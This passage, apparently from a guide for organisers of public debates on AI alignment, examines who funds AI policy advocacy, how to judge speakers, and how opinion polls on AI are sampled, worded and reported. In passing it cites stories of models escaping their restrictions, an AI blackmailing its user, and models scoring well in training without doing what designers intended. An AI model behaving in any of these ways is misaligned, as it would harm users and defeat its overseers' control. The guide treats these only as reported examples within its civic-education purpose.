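The AI Policy Institute and Fathom commission surveys and present the results to legislators and the press. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that US voters prefer mandatory safety standards both to no regulation and to a ban. Fathom gave its 2026 survey exclusively to Axios, whose article *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies to set the rules. That result suits Fathom, which has promoted having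 independent bodies certify AI products. The result may still be correct, but it is worth checking how the questions were worded before relying on it.

The institutes concerned with present harms rely mostly on charitable foundations. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 to make data and AI "work for people and society". In 2025, the institute surveyed British attitudes to particular uses of AI. The AI Now Institute in New York argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the main problem is the power AI gives to the companies that own it. Both institutes take part in debates about regulation, but they start from the harms that critics of extinction talk say others neglect.

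### Money in American elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 US congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

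By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had given at most two-fifths of the money raised by Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, although Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the company as the network's chief funder. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised over $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. The company gave another $20 million in July, and Amodei also gave $1 million personally. Anthropic had forbidden the group to spend the first donation on campaign advertisements, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported after observers had assumed otherwise. The restriction matters less than it seems to, since a donation that covers the group's educational work can free other money for elections.

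*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal records, that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one contest in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

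The networks did not always talk about AI, and some of their messages would not help a voter decide how to regulate it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

A company's staff may also disagree with its leaders. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to the other side. "OpenAI's position" can therefore mean its official papers, its president's donations or the views of its researchers.

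### How to judge a speaker

Four questions help an organiser, a journalist or a voter decide how much checking a speaker's claim needs:

1. Who pays the speaker? Audited accounts and official filings are better evidence than a group's own description of its donors.
2. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? The gain may be money, votes, influence or a favourable law.
3. Can anyone check the claim? A speaker should be able to name a record or a measurement that would show it to be wrong.
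4. Does the speaker publish evidence against their own view? A disclosure that the law requires counts for less than one that the speaker could have withheld.

The answers don't show whether the claim is true, because a speaker can be right or wrong regardless of what they stand to gain.

The third question often takes some work to answer, because speakers can choose a measure that flatters them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI industry's super PACs. A spokesman announced that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White set aside the races in which Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite. In the competitive races that remained, Fairshake had backed the winner in 10 of 18, and about half of its money had gone to losers.

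#### A developer: Anthropic

Anthropic's income comes from customers and investors, so it depends on people believing that its models are powerful and that the company can manage them. Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

Anthropic's policy proposals would restrict the company in some ways and help it in others. Anthropic (2026) wants outside evaluation of the most capable models, fines for unsafe practices and a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous release, all of which would apply to its own products. It also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Whether or not these last two proposals improved safety, they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

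In the same announcement, Anthropic states that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The makers of that software can confirm or dispute each flaw. Anthropic's claim that its proposal is the strongest from any frontier laboratory or policymaker is harder to check, because there is no agreed measure of strength. Within about two months, two members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence outright.

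On the fourth question, Anthropic has published findings it could have kept to itself. In its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). This was the lowest figure for any institution, far below the 43 percent for independent experts. But the survey was not entirely against Anthropic's interests, because 71 percent wanted the government involved, as Anthropic does. The prospectus for its share sale is weaker evidence of candour, because American securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the prospectus's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

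#### A campaign group: the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute publishes detailed accounts of its funding. Its *Finances* page mentions more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors since 2014. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor supplied 99 percent of that year's $45.4 million income. The donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The foundation is separate from LessWrong's operator, which has a similar name. The two documents are consistent because the number of donations reveals little about where most of the money comes from.

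The money probably came originally from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whom the institute calls its largest donor by far. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, which partly serves as an endowment, at $665.8 million. Buterin has since moved away from the institute because of its turn to cultural and political advocacy, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. If so, the largest donor does not control the institute's message. But the institute has little need to persuade new donors to fund its work.

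The institute takes no money from governments or AI companies and has no product to sell. If people believe its warnings, it gains influence and comes closer to the ban it wants. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, though its largest expense was $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It also has a tie to the industry through Tallinn, one of its five directors, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

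Two days after the November elections, its head of US policy issued a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). "Winning" is too vague to check, but two election results fit Kleinman's view. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed lost, as Stan reported. However, people may oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, and the defeated Republicans included some whom the pro-safety network supported.

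The institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Two-thirds of them thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which goes against the institute's position, but most of the other results supported it.

Anthropic has far more money at stake than the institute, but the institute depends on a single source of income. An organiser who wants to tell an audience how large the risk is should not rely on either alone.

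### Whether developers gain from talk of risk

Critics accuse AI developers of warning about AI out of self-interest. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects this charge and describes three versions of it. One version is that the warnings are advertising, because software powerful enough to kill everyone must also be capable of office work. Another is that companies want to distract people from present harms. The third is that they want regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to their own benefit, in this case through rules that favour large companies because start-ups can't afford to comply.

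The version about regulation has had the most political support. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026.

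Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressed his agreement with Vice President Vance about useful applications. Agreeing with the government does not rebut the charge of regulatory capture, but the text of the laws partly does. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. That spares nearly all start-ups, though it could still favour the largest companies if a rival grew past the threshold.

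The four questions apply to the accusers too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in young AI companies have their own reasons to prefer light rules.

Alexander makes three arguments in reply:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more.
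- The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.
- As corporate plots, these would be very stupid ones.

The first argument is the strongest, because it would hold even if every executive were lying. It shows that people without shares in an AI company reach similar estimates, though not that the researchers are right. The second is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still profit from their beliefs and may find it easier to hold profitable ones. The third depends on warnings putting investors off, which is uncertain. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, so the warnings in its prospectus evidently didn't frighten investors away. But investors had many other reasons to buy, so the rise can't show whether the warnings attracted them.

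Journalists at the American technology site TechCrunch came to a mixed view in September 2026 when they debated whether AI companies' warnings about the end of humanity reflect real concern or are a way of showing off. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of their discussion, records Kirsten Korosec's argument that stories of models escaping their restrictions show what a company can do, even if nobody planned them as marketing. Sean O'Kane thought that recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, looked more like companies losing track of their models than like publicity. Anthony Ha pointed out that Jacob Coxon's opinion had ended his job at Anthropic.

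The election money also fits poorly with the charge that OpenAI wants regulation to crush its rivals, because its president, Brockman, helped to fund a network that fights regulation. The charge is easier to make against Anthropic, whose money supports groups that want more rules.

Miotti and colleagues accuse the companies of the opposite, playing down the risk of extinction. They report that Anthropic's head of growth described constantly adjusting the company's communications to be "softer". They also recall a US senator asking Sam Altman whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment. A company could well do both, alarming governments while reassuring customers. Comparing what it tells investors, legislators and customers about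 the same model would show whether it does.

### Who is missing

The discussion is concentrated in a few countries. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on governing AI. Campaigns show the same pattern. ControlAI's mailing list of over 200,000 people is about a quarter British and the rest American, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI's leaders plan to give priority to the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, because they want powerful countries whose governments they can influence democratically. That is a reasonable way to seek a ban, but it excludes most of the people a ban would affect from the discussion.

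Language narrows the discussion further. The Future of Life Institute offers its website in English, French and German, and notes that some of the translations are machine-produced. The Chinese article on TechCrunch's debate shows that arguments do reach other languages, but in that case Chinese readers received a debate among Americans. English speakers seldom hear discussions in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish, so they may underestimate how much discussion there is.

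The technology industry has by far the best access to government of any profession, at least in Britain. The assessment of ControlAI counted meetings about AI at Britain's technology ministry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Industry outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, against 28 for everyone outside the industry. The assessment was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, but the counts come from public government disclosures. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures do not show what anyone said.

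Other professions with strong concerns have no comparable organisation in the discussion. In Anthropic's survey, people in arts and design were the most worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, followed by educators. The table above includes no trade unions or professional associations. When these groups comment on AI, they mainly discuss jobs, copyright or classrooms, and seldom alignment.

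Knowledge of AI also varies with income and education. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and put 15 percent in the lowest group. Of these, 78 percent had no college degree, and the group's incomes were middling to low. Black and Hispanic Americans made up 42 percent of the group, and 29 percent had never used an AI tool. Seventy percent were nonetheless concerned about AI's long-term effects. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on safety, people in this group were unusually willing to name AI companies' executives and engineers, who have the most to gain, and named them as often as university researchers.

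People who are missing from the discussion may also want something different. An immediate pause in development until safety is proven was the second most popular policy option among households with incomes below $50,000, but was not in the top three among those above $50,000. It was also in the top three among women and people without a degree, but not among men or graduates. The differences in support may be small, but they suggest that a debate among well-paid graduates would give an immediate pause less support than the wider public does.

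## Measuring what people know and what they think

Campaigners who want different laws can often cite the same opinion poll. When the AI Policy Institute surveyed American voters in June 2026, 63 percent chose a ban on more powerful AI systems in one question and 21 percent chose it in another, because the two questions offered different alternatives to the ban. Most published polls also measure what people want, and few test what they know, which is a further problem for anyone organising a debate.

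An organiser who runs a survey has to take four steps. Anyone who relies on somebody else's survey can check how the pollster took them:

1. Decide whether to measure awareness, attitudes or knowledge.
2. Decide whose views matter, and choose a sample that represents those people.
3. Write the questions, and test whether a different wording would change the answers.
4. Publish the limits along with the results.

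### Attitudes in the autumn of 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans in September 2026, soon after the online panic about extinction. Politico commissioned an online poll from Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American super PAC network. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of such risks are sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

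The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a very or extremely important priority. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

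Other surveys asked about AI more generally. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of them and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. They include one by the Pew Research Center and one that Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post. Another of the five, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the full wording and every answer. The table paraphrases all the questions except Quinnipiac's.

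| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How large is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, randomly recruited panel | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
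| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | Extremely bad 17%, extremely good 2% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults, randomly recruited panel | Does AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Concerned 52%, excited 9%, middle answer 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults, randomly recruited panel | What impact will AI have on the US over ten years? | Negative 39%, positive 18%, equal 35%, not sure 8% |

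When Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This is consistent with the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival, because the survival question didn't specify a cause. The 73 percent includes people who fear that terrorists will design a virus with AI as well as people who fear a system nobody can switch off, so not all of them are worried about misalignment. In the comparison, people who fear both dangers had to pick one, so some people outside the 33 percent also worry about autonomous agents.

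The Quinnipiac poll shows that more people put misuse first, but each of them may be only slightly more worried about it. One of the university's computer scientists therefore went slightly too far in concluding that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI. To measure how strong each worry is, a pollster has to ask about the two dangers separately and on the same scale. Anthropic came closer to this in its survey of late 2025, which listed 20 possible harms and let people flag as many as they liked. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all came ahead of AI "going rogue", so the order holds with a different kind of question.

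The September panic seems to have had little effect on general attitudes toward AI. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly at 63 percent in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64 percent seven months later. Neither comparison covers extinction, so concern about that may still have risen.

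Attitudes toward AI have clearly worsened over a longer period. Pew found about two people concerned about AI for every one excited about it in 2021, and more than five in 2026. The 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI, which may account for part of the difference.

Attitudes also depend on which use of AI people have in mind. In Annenberg's surveys, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 6 percent expected a positive effect on privacy. A single figure for "support for AI" does not show these differences.

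### Awareness

Measures of awareness are simple, but their results can depend on which answers a survey offers and how they are grouped. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked adults how much they had heard about AI and offered three answers. 48 percent said "a lot", 48 percent "a little" and the rest nothing. Annenberg offered five answers at about the same time, and 27 percent chose "a great deal", 18 percent "a lot" and 34 percent "a moderate amount". Annenberg counts all three groups as having high awareness, so a journalist could report that either 48 or 78 percent of Americans were highly aware of AI at that time.

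Annenberg's data also show how much individual answers shift. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and correlated their two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The actual correlation was 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI and 0.64 for the impact they expected it to have. Some people had no doubt heard more in the meantime, but the overall level did not rise, and people may have no clear idea of how much "a lot" is.

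People often associate AI with chatbots. When Pew asked respondents what technology AI brings to mind, about three in ten named one. None of the awareness questions above mentions alignment.

Surveys in other countries have mostly covered awareness and use. For *Generative AI and news report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States about their use of AI, its likely effects on society and its place in journalism. PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage* reports that by the summer of 2025, 90 percent had heard of at least one AI tool, 73 percent had heard of ChatGPT, and weekly use had risen from 18 to 34 percent in a year. Pew found similar awareness in the United States in 2025, where 95 percent had heard at least a little about AI.

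These results include nothing comparable to the American questions on human survival or loss of control. Neither does the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, which asked about particular uses of AI. An organiser outside the United States should ask local people such questions, because there is no good reason to assume that the American answers apply there.

### Knowledge

The most useful test of what the public knows dates from August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and released the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the data, reports the answers to four questions:

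| Question | Correct answer | Chose it | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Mainly play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules for writing (33%) |
| What is the AI doing when it answers? | Guessing which words should come next | 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
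| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

The third result is even weaker than it looks, because the question had four possible answers and people guessing at random would have been right 25 percent of the time. However, many chatbots can also search the web, so people who had seen one do so had some reason to think of a database.

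The second question matters more for a debate on alignment, because the one-third of adults who thought programmers had written the rules will find it hard to see why a company can't simply remove a bad rule.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to improve people's understanding of them much. Among regular users, 27 percent knew what a chatbot does when it answers, about the same as among everyone else. Non-users did slightly better than users on hallucination, by 52 to 49 percent, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and one of them, Ognyanova, concluded that use appears to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". An organiser who recruits regular users for a debate cannot assume that they need less explanation.

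Li and colleagues ran a scenario study with 960 people. They invented a chatbot, Waso, so that opinions of a real brand would not affect the answers. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts. In another, a college student asks about current events, and Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled article. The researchers compared how far people recognised 12 kinds of failure.

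This method suits people who lack the vocabulary to describe a failure but would recognise one. It also shows which kinds of failure an explanation has to cover. However, the scenarios are based on reported chatbot incidents, so they test awareness of how current products fail, not of how people could lose control of a more capable system.

None of these surveys tests knowledge of alignment. Searchlight's question about how AI learns comes closest. Bryson Gillette's test covered what AI can already do, not whether it does what people intend. So nobody can say what share of the public understands the problem, although many polls measure worry about it.

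An organiser can fill part of this gap with a few true-or-false statements. The answers have to be ones that experts accept regardless of how worried they are, which rules out anything about how likely a catastrophe is. The following four are untried examples:

- Programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance. (False)
- An AI system can score highly in training without doing what its designers wanted. (True)
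- Developers can read a model's numbers and predict what it will do in any new situation. (False)
- A system that passes every test may still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. (True)

Half of the statements are false, so a person who agrees with everything gets only half right. The test also needs a "don't know" option, because otherwise lucky guesses count as knowledge. Before using it, the organiser should try it on a few people and ask them what they thought each statement meant.

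### Choosing the sample

Surveys that seem to describe "Americans" often cover different populations. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, Annenberg surveyed adults, and Anthropic surveyed internet users aged 16 and over. Sampling likely voters makes sense for an election campaign but is a poor choice for a public debate, because people who rarely vote are often already missing from the discussion.

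How a pollster finds respondents matters more than how many there are. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for example by writing to random addresses or calling random phone numbers. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Pollsters then apply weights, which count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weights cannot correct for a difference the pollster has not measured, such as a greater interest in technology among people who join online panels.

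Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. Estimates of rare and extreme opinions are especially vulnerable, because a few careless or joking respondents can multiply them. The 17 percent in Politico's online poll who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity may include some such respondents.

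The AI Policy Institute defends its opt-in panels by citing a 2023 check in which the polling company YouGov asked some of the same questions and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panelists also volunteered to join, so both samples could be skewed in the same direction. Comparing the institute's results on a few questions with Pew's or Annenberg's would be a stricter test.

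A very large sample does not correct for an unrepresentative panel. Anthropic's survey had 51,993 respondents and a stated margin of error of 0.6 points. Its size makes it possible to compare states, but the margin would have been just as small if everyone on the panel had been unusually keen on technology.

Few organisers can afford a national random sample, and many won't need one. An organiser who only wants to know whether one explanation works better than another can recruit volunteers and assign the explanations at random, since anything unusual about the volunteers will then affect both groups about equally. But the organiser cannot present the volunteers' average opinion as the public's.

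### Writing the questions

Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In Pew's survey, 37 percent did so and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's question in March offered no middle answer, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. The negative shares were similar, at 52 percent for Pew and 55 percent for Quinnipiac. The questions are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaving out a middle option can make a divided public look more enthusiastic than it is.

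A "not sure" option has a similar effect. Pew offered one when it asked about the pace of AI, and 16 percent chose it, while 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it too slow. AP-NORC's poll offered three answers, and almost no one was left undecided. In that poll, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was practically the same in both polls. People who think AI is moving too fast seem to hold a firmer opinion than people who are content with the pace, some of whom may not have thought about it.

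Forced-choice questions, which make people pick from set options, can completely change the result. The table compares four questions that each offered some kind of halt to AI development as an answer.

| Survey (2026) | The halt on offer | The alternatives | Chose the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September | A pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continued development | 48% |
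| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | A stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety | Three other options, including a slowdown (47%) | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same temporary ban | Mandatory safety measures | 21% |

The surveys differ in date and sample, but the two results from the AI Policy Institute come from the same survey and use the same description of the ban. Support for a ban also depended on the alternative in the institute's question on local data centres. 57 percent chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no rules on AI, and 38 percent did when the alternative came with safety rules. People who chose the ban only in the first case apparently wanted some control over AI, and the ban was the only form offered. Supporters of a ban who cite the 63 percent, and opponents who cite the 21 percent, should name the alternative that respondents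 were given.

Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or to finish sooner. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of the June survey, includes three statements prone to it. In one, 84 percent agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. That statement also combines two claims, so a person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor it cannot answer accurately. The other two, on an "off switch" and on proving control before building systems smarter than humans, drew 86 and 82 percent agreement.

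No one can tell how much of this agreement is bias, because all three statements are worded in the same direction. A pollster can find out by giving a random half of the respondents the opposite statement, for instance that the risk of losing control is small and Congress need not act. If 84 percent agree with the original and 30 percent with its opposite, at least 14 percent would agree with whichever statement they were given, and the true level of support is lower than 84 percent.

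The institute describes its questions as balanced and says it paired each policy option with its strongest objection, which is true of many of them. Two questions, on government safety testing and on a formal safety review, summarise the arguments of supporters and critics, and 59 and 65 percent were in favour. But the question behind its best-known result, in which mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, contains no argument against standards. The option for standards mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option for no regulation mentions no benefits, such as faster medical progress. Most voters evidently want some regulation, since they supported it even after reading the critics' case, but the 78 percent figure overstates how many do.

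Sponsors can also word a question to favor one answer. The American campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users. In response, 63 percent said yes and 17 percent said no. Respondents were given specific dangers to worry about just before they answered. The examples also mix two problems, because a person who builds a weapon with AI is misusing it, while a system that blackmails its user may be misaligned. A neutral version would drop the examples or ask about each one separately.

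A summary of survey results can mislead even when the questions are worded fairly. Anthropic asked people to rate how worried they were about each harm on a five-point scale and counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. It found that 64 percent worried about losing jobs to AI, but that figure combines people who were somewhat worried with people who were extremely worried. Quinnipiac's 73 percent also combines different levels of concern, though Quinnipiac reports separately that only 38 percent were "very concerned".

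### Reporting the limits

Most polls come with a margin of error, which tells readers how far a result might be from the true figure because of chance in who happened to be picked. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the usual margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 0.98 / √*n*

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the 0.5s represent an evenly split opinion, which gives the largest margin of error. For the 1,007 voters the AI Policy Institute interviewed, the formula gives 0.98 / √1,007, which is about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, but the institute states a margin of 4.2 points.

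The difference comes from weighting. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and 50 are graduates, which is more than their share of the population. To correct for this, the pollster counts each graduate as half a person and each of the others as one and a half. The weights still add up to 100, but the result depends heavily on half of the sample. The effective sample size is approximately the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100² / (50 × 0.25 + 50 × 2.25), or 80. The 100 interviews are about as informative as 80 from a simple random sample.

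The institute doesn't publish this "effective sample size", but anyone can work it out by turning the first formula round:

effective *n* = (0.98 / margin)² = (0.98 / 0.042)² ≈ 544

The survey of 1,007 voters therefore carries about as much information as a simple random sample of 544. Annenberg's figures confirm the method. Annenberg states that weighting reduces its effective sample size by a factor of 1.67, which takes it from 1,320 to 790, and the formula then gives the published margin of error of 3.5 points.

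The same calculation for other polls shows that some pollsters make no allowance for weighting:

| Survey | Interviews | Stated margin | Margin for a simple random sample | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | 544 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±4.7 | ±3.1 | 435 |
| Searchlight, August 2025 | 2,301 | ±3.2 | ±2.0 | 940 |
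| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | 1,140 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.7 | ±2.2 | 1,320 |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | No visible allowance |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | No visible allowance |

The margin of error for February comes from Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). CBS News and Politico interviewed the same number of people, but CBS News states a larger margin because it includes a source of error that Politico appears to leave out. The larger margin does not mean the CBS News poll is less precise. Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but published the margin for an unweighted one. Readers who compare polls by their stated margins will therefore sometimes prefer the less careful pollster.

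Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. The AI Policy Institute's sample included about 339 Republicans. If weighting reduces the effective sample size by the same proportion for them as for the full sample, it falls to about 183 and the margin is 7 points. In the survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted an off switch, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those over 64, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

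Changes over time should be read with the same caution. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centres in Annenberg's surveys rose by 12 points, and Annenberg calculates that the true increase was probably between 7 and 17. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2 points. Newspapers often report changes of that size, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2, so opinion may not have changed.

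Even a correct margin covers only chance. It leaves out unrepresentative panels and leading questions, which can do far more damage. Changing the alternative to a ban on more powerful AI moved the AI Policy Institute's result by 42 points, ten times its stated margin. An organiser who publishes a survey should therefore print the following beside the results:

- the exact wording of each question and every answer on offer, with the share who were not sure
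- the name of whoever paid for the survey
- the dates of the interviews, and any major AI news at the time
- how the pollster found the respondents, and the effective sample size

A headline about a poll should use the same wording as the poll question. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, but International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported their concern as fear. Politico's pollsters asked how large the risk was, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported the answers as terror, although a person can rate a risk as "moderate" without being terrified.

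## Deciding what to explain and how to word it

Most adults in the Searchlight survey did not know how AI systems learn to write, so a public explanation of alignment has to start with more basic facts than most specialists would choose. It also has to be short, because people at a meeting or reading a leaflet will remember only a few points. Whoever picks those points has a good deal of influence over the debate that follows.

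An organiser can keep that influence in check by marking every point with one of these labels:

- *Established*: a record or an experiment supports the point, and specialists accept it whether or not they expect a catastrophe.
- *Disputed*: the point is about a fact, and informed people disagree on it.
- *Value question*: people who agreed on every fact could still answer it differently.

The organiser can check whether a point is established by showing the text to one specialist who is very worried about AI and one who is not. If either objects, the point is disputed or badly worded.

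### The minimum content

| Subject | What a citizen needs to know | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to do better on it. The model can score well without doing what they wanted. | Established |
| Tests | A test can show that a model does something. It cannot show that the model never will. | Established |
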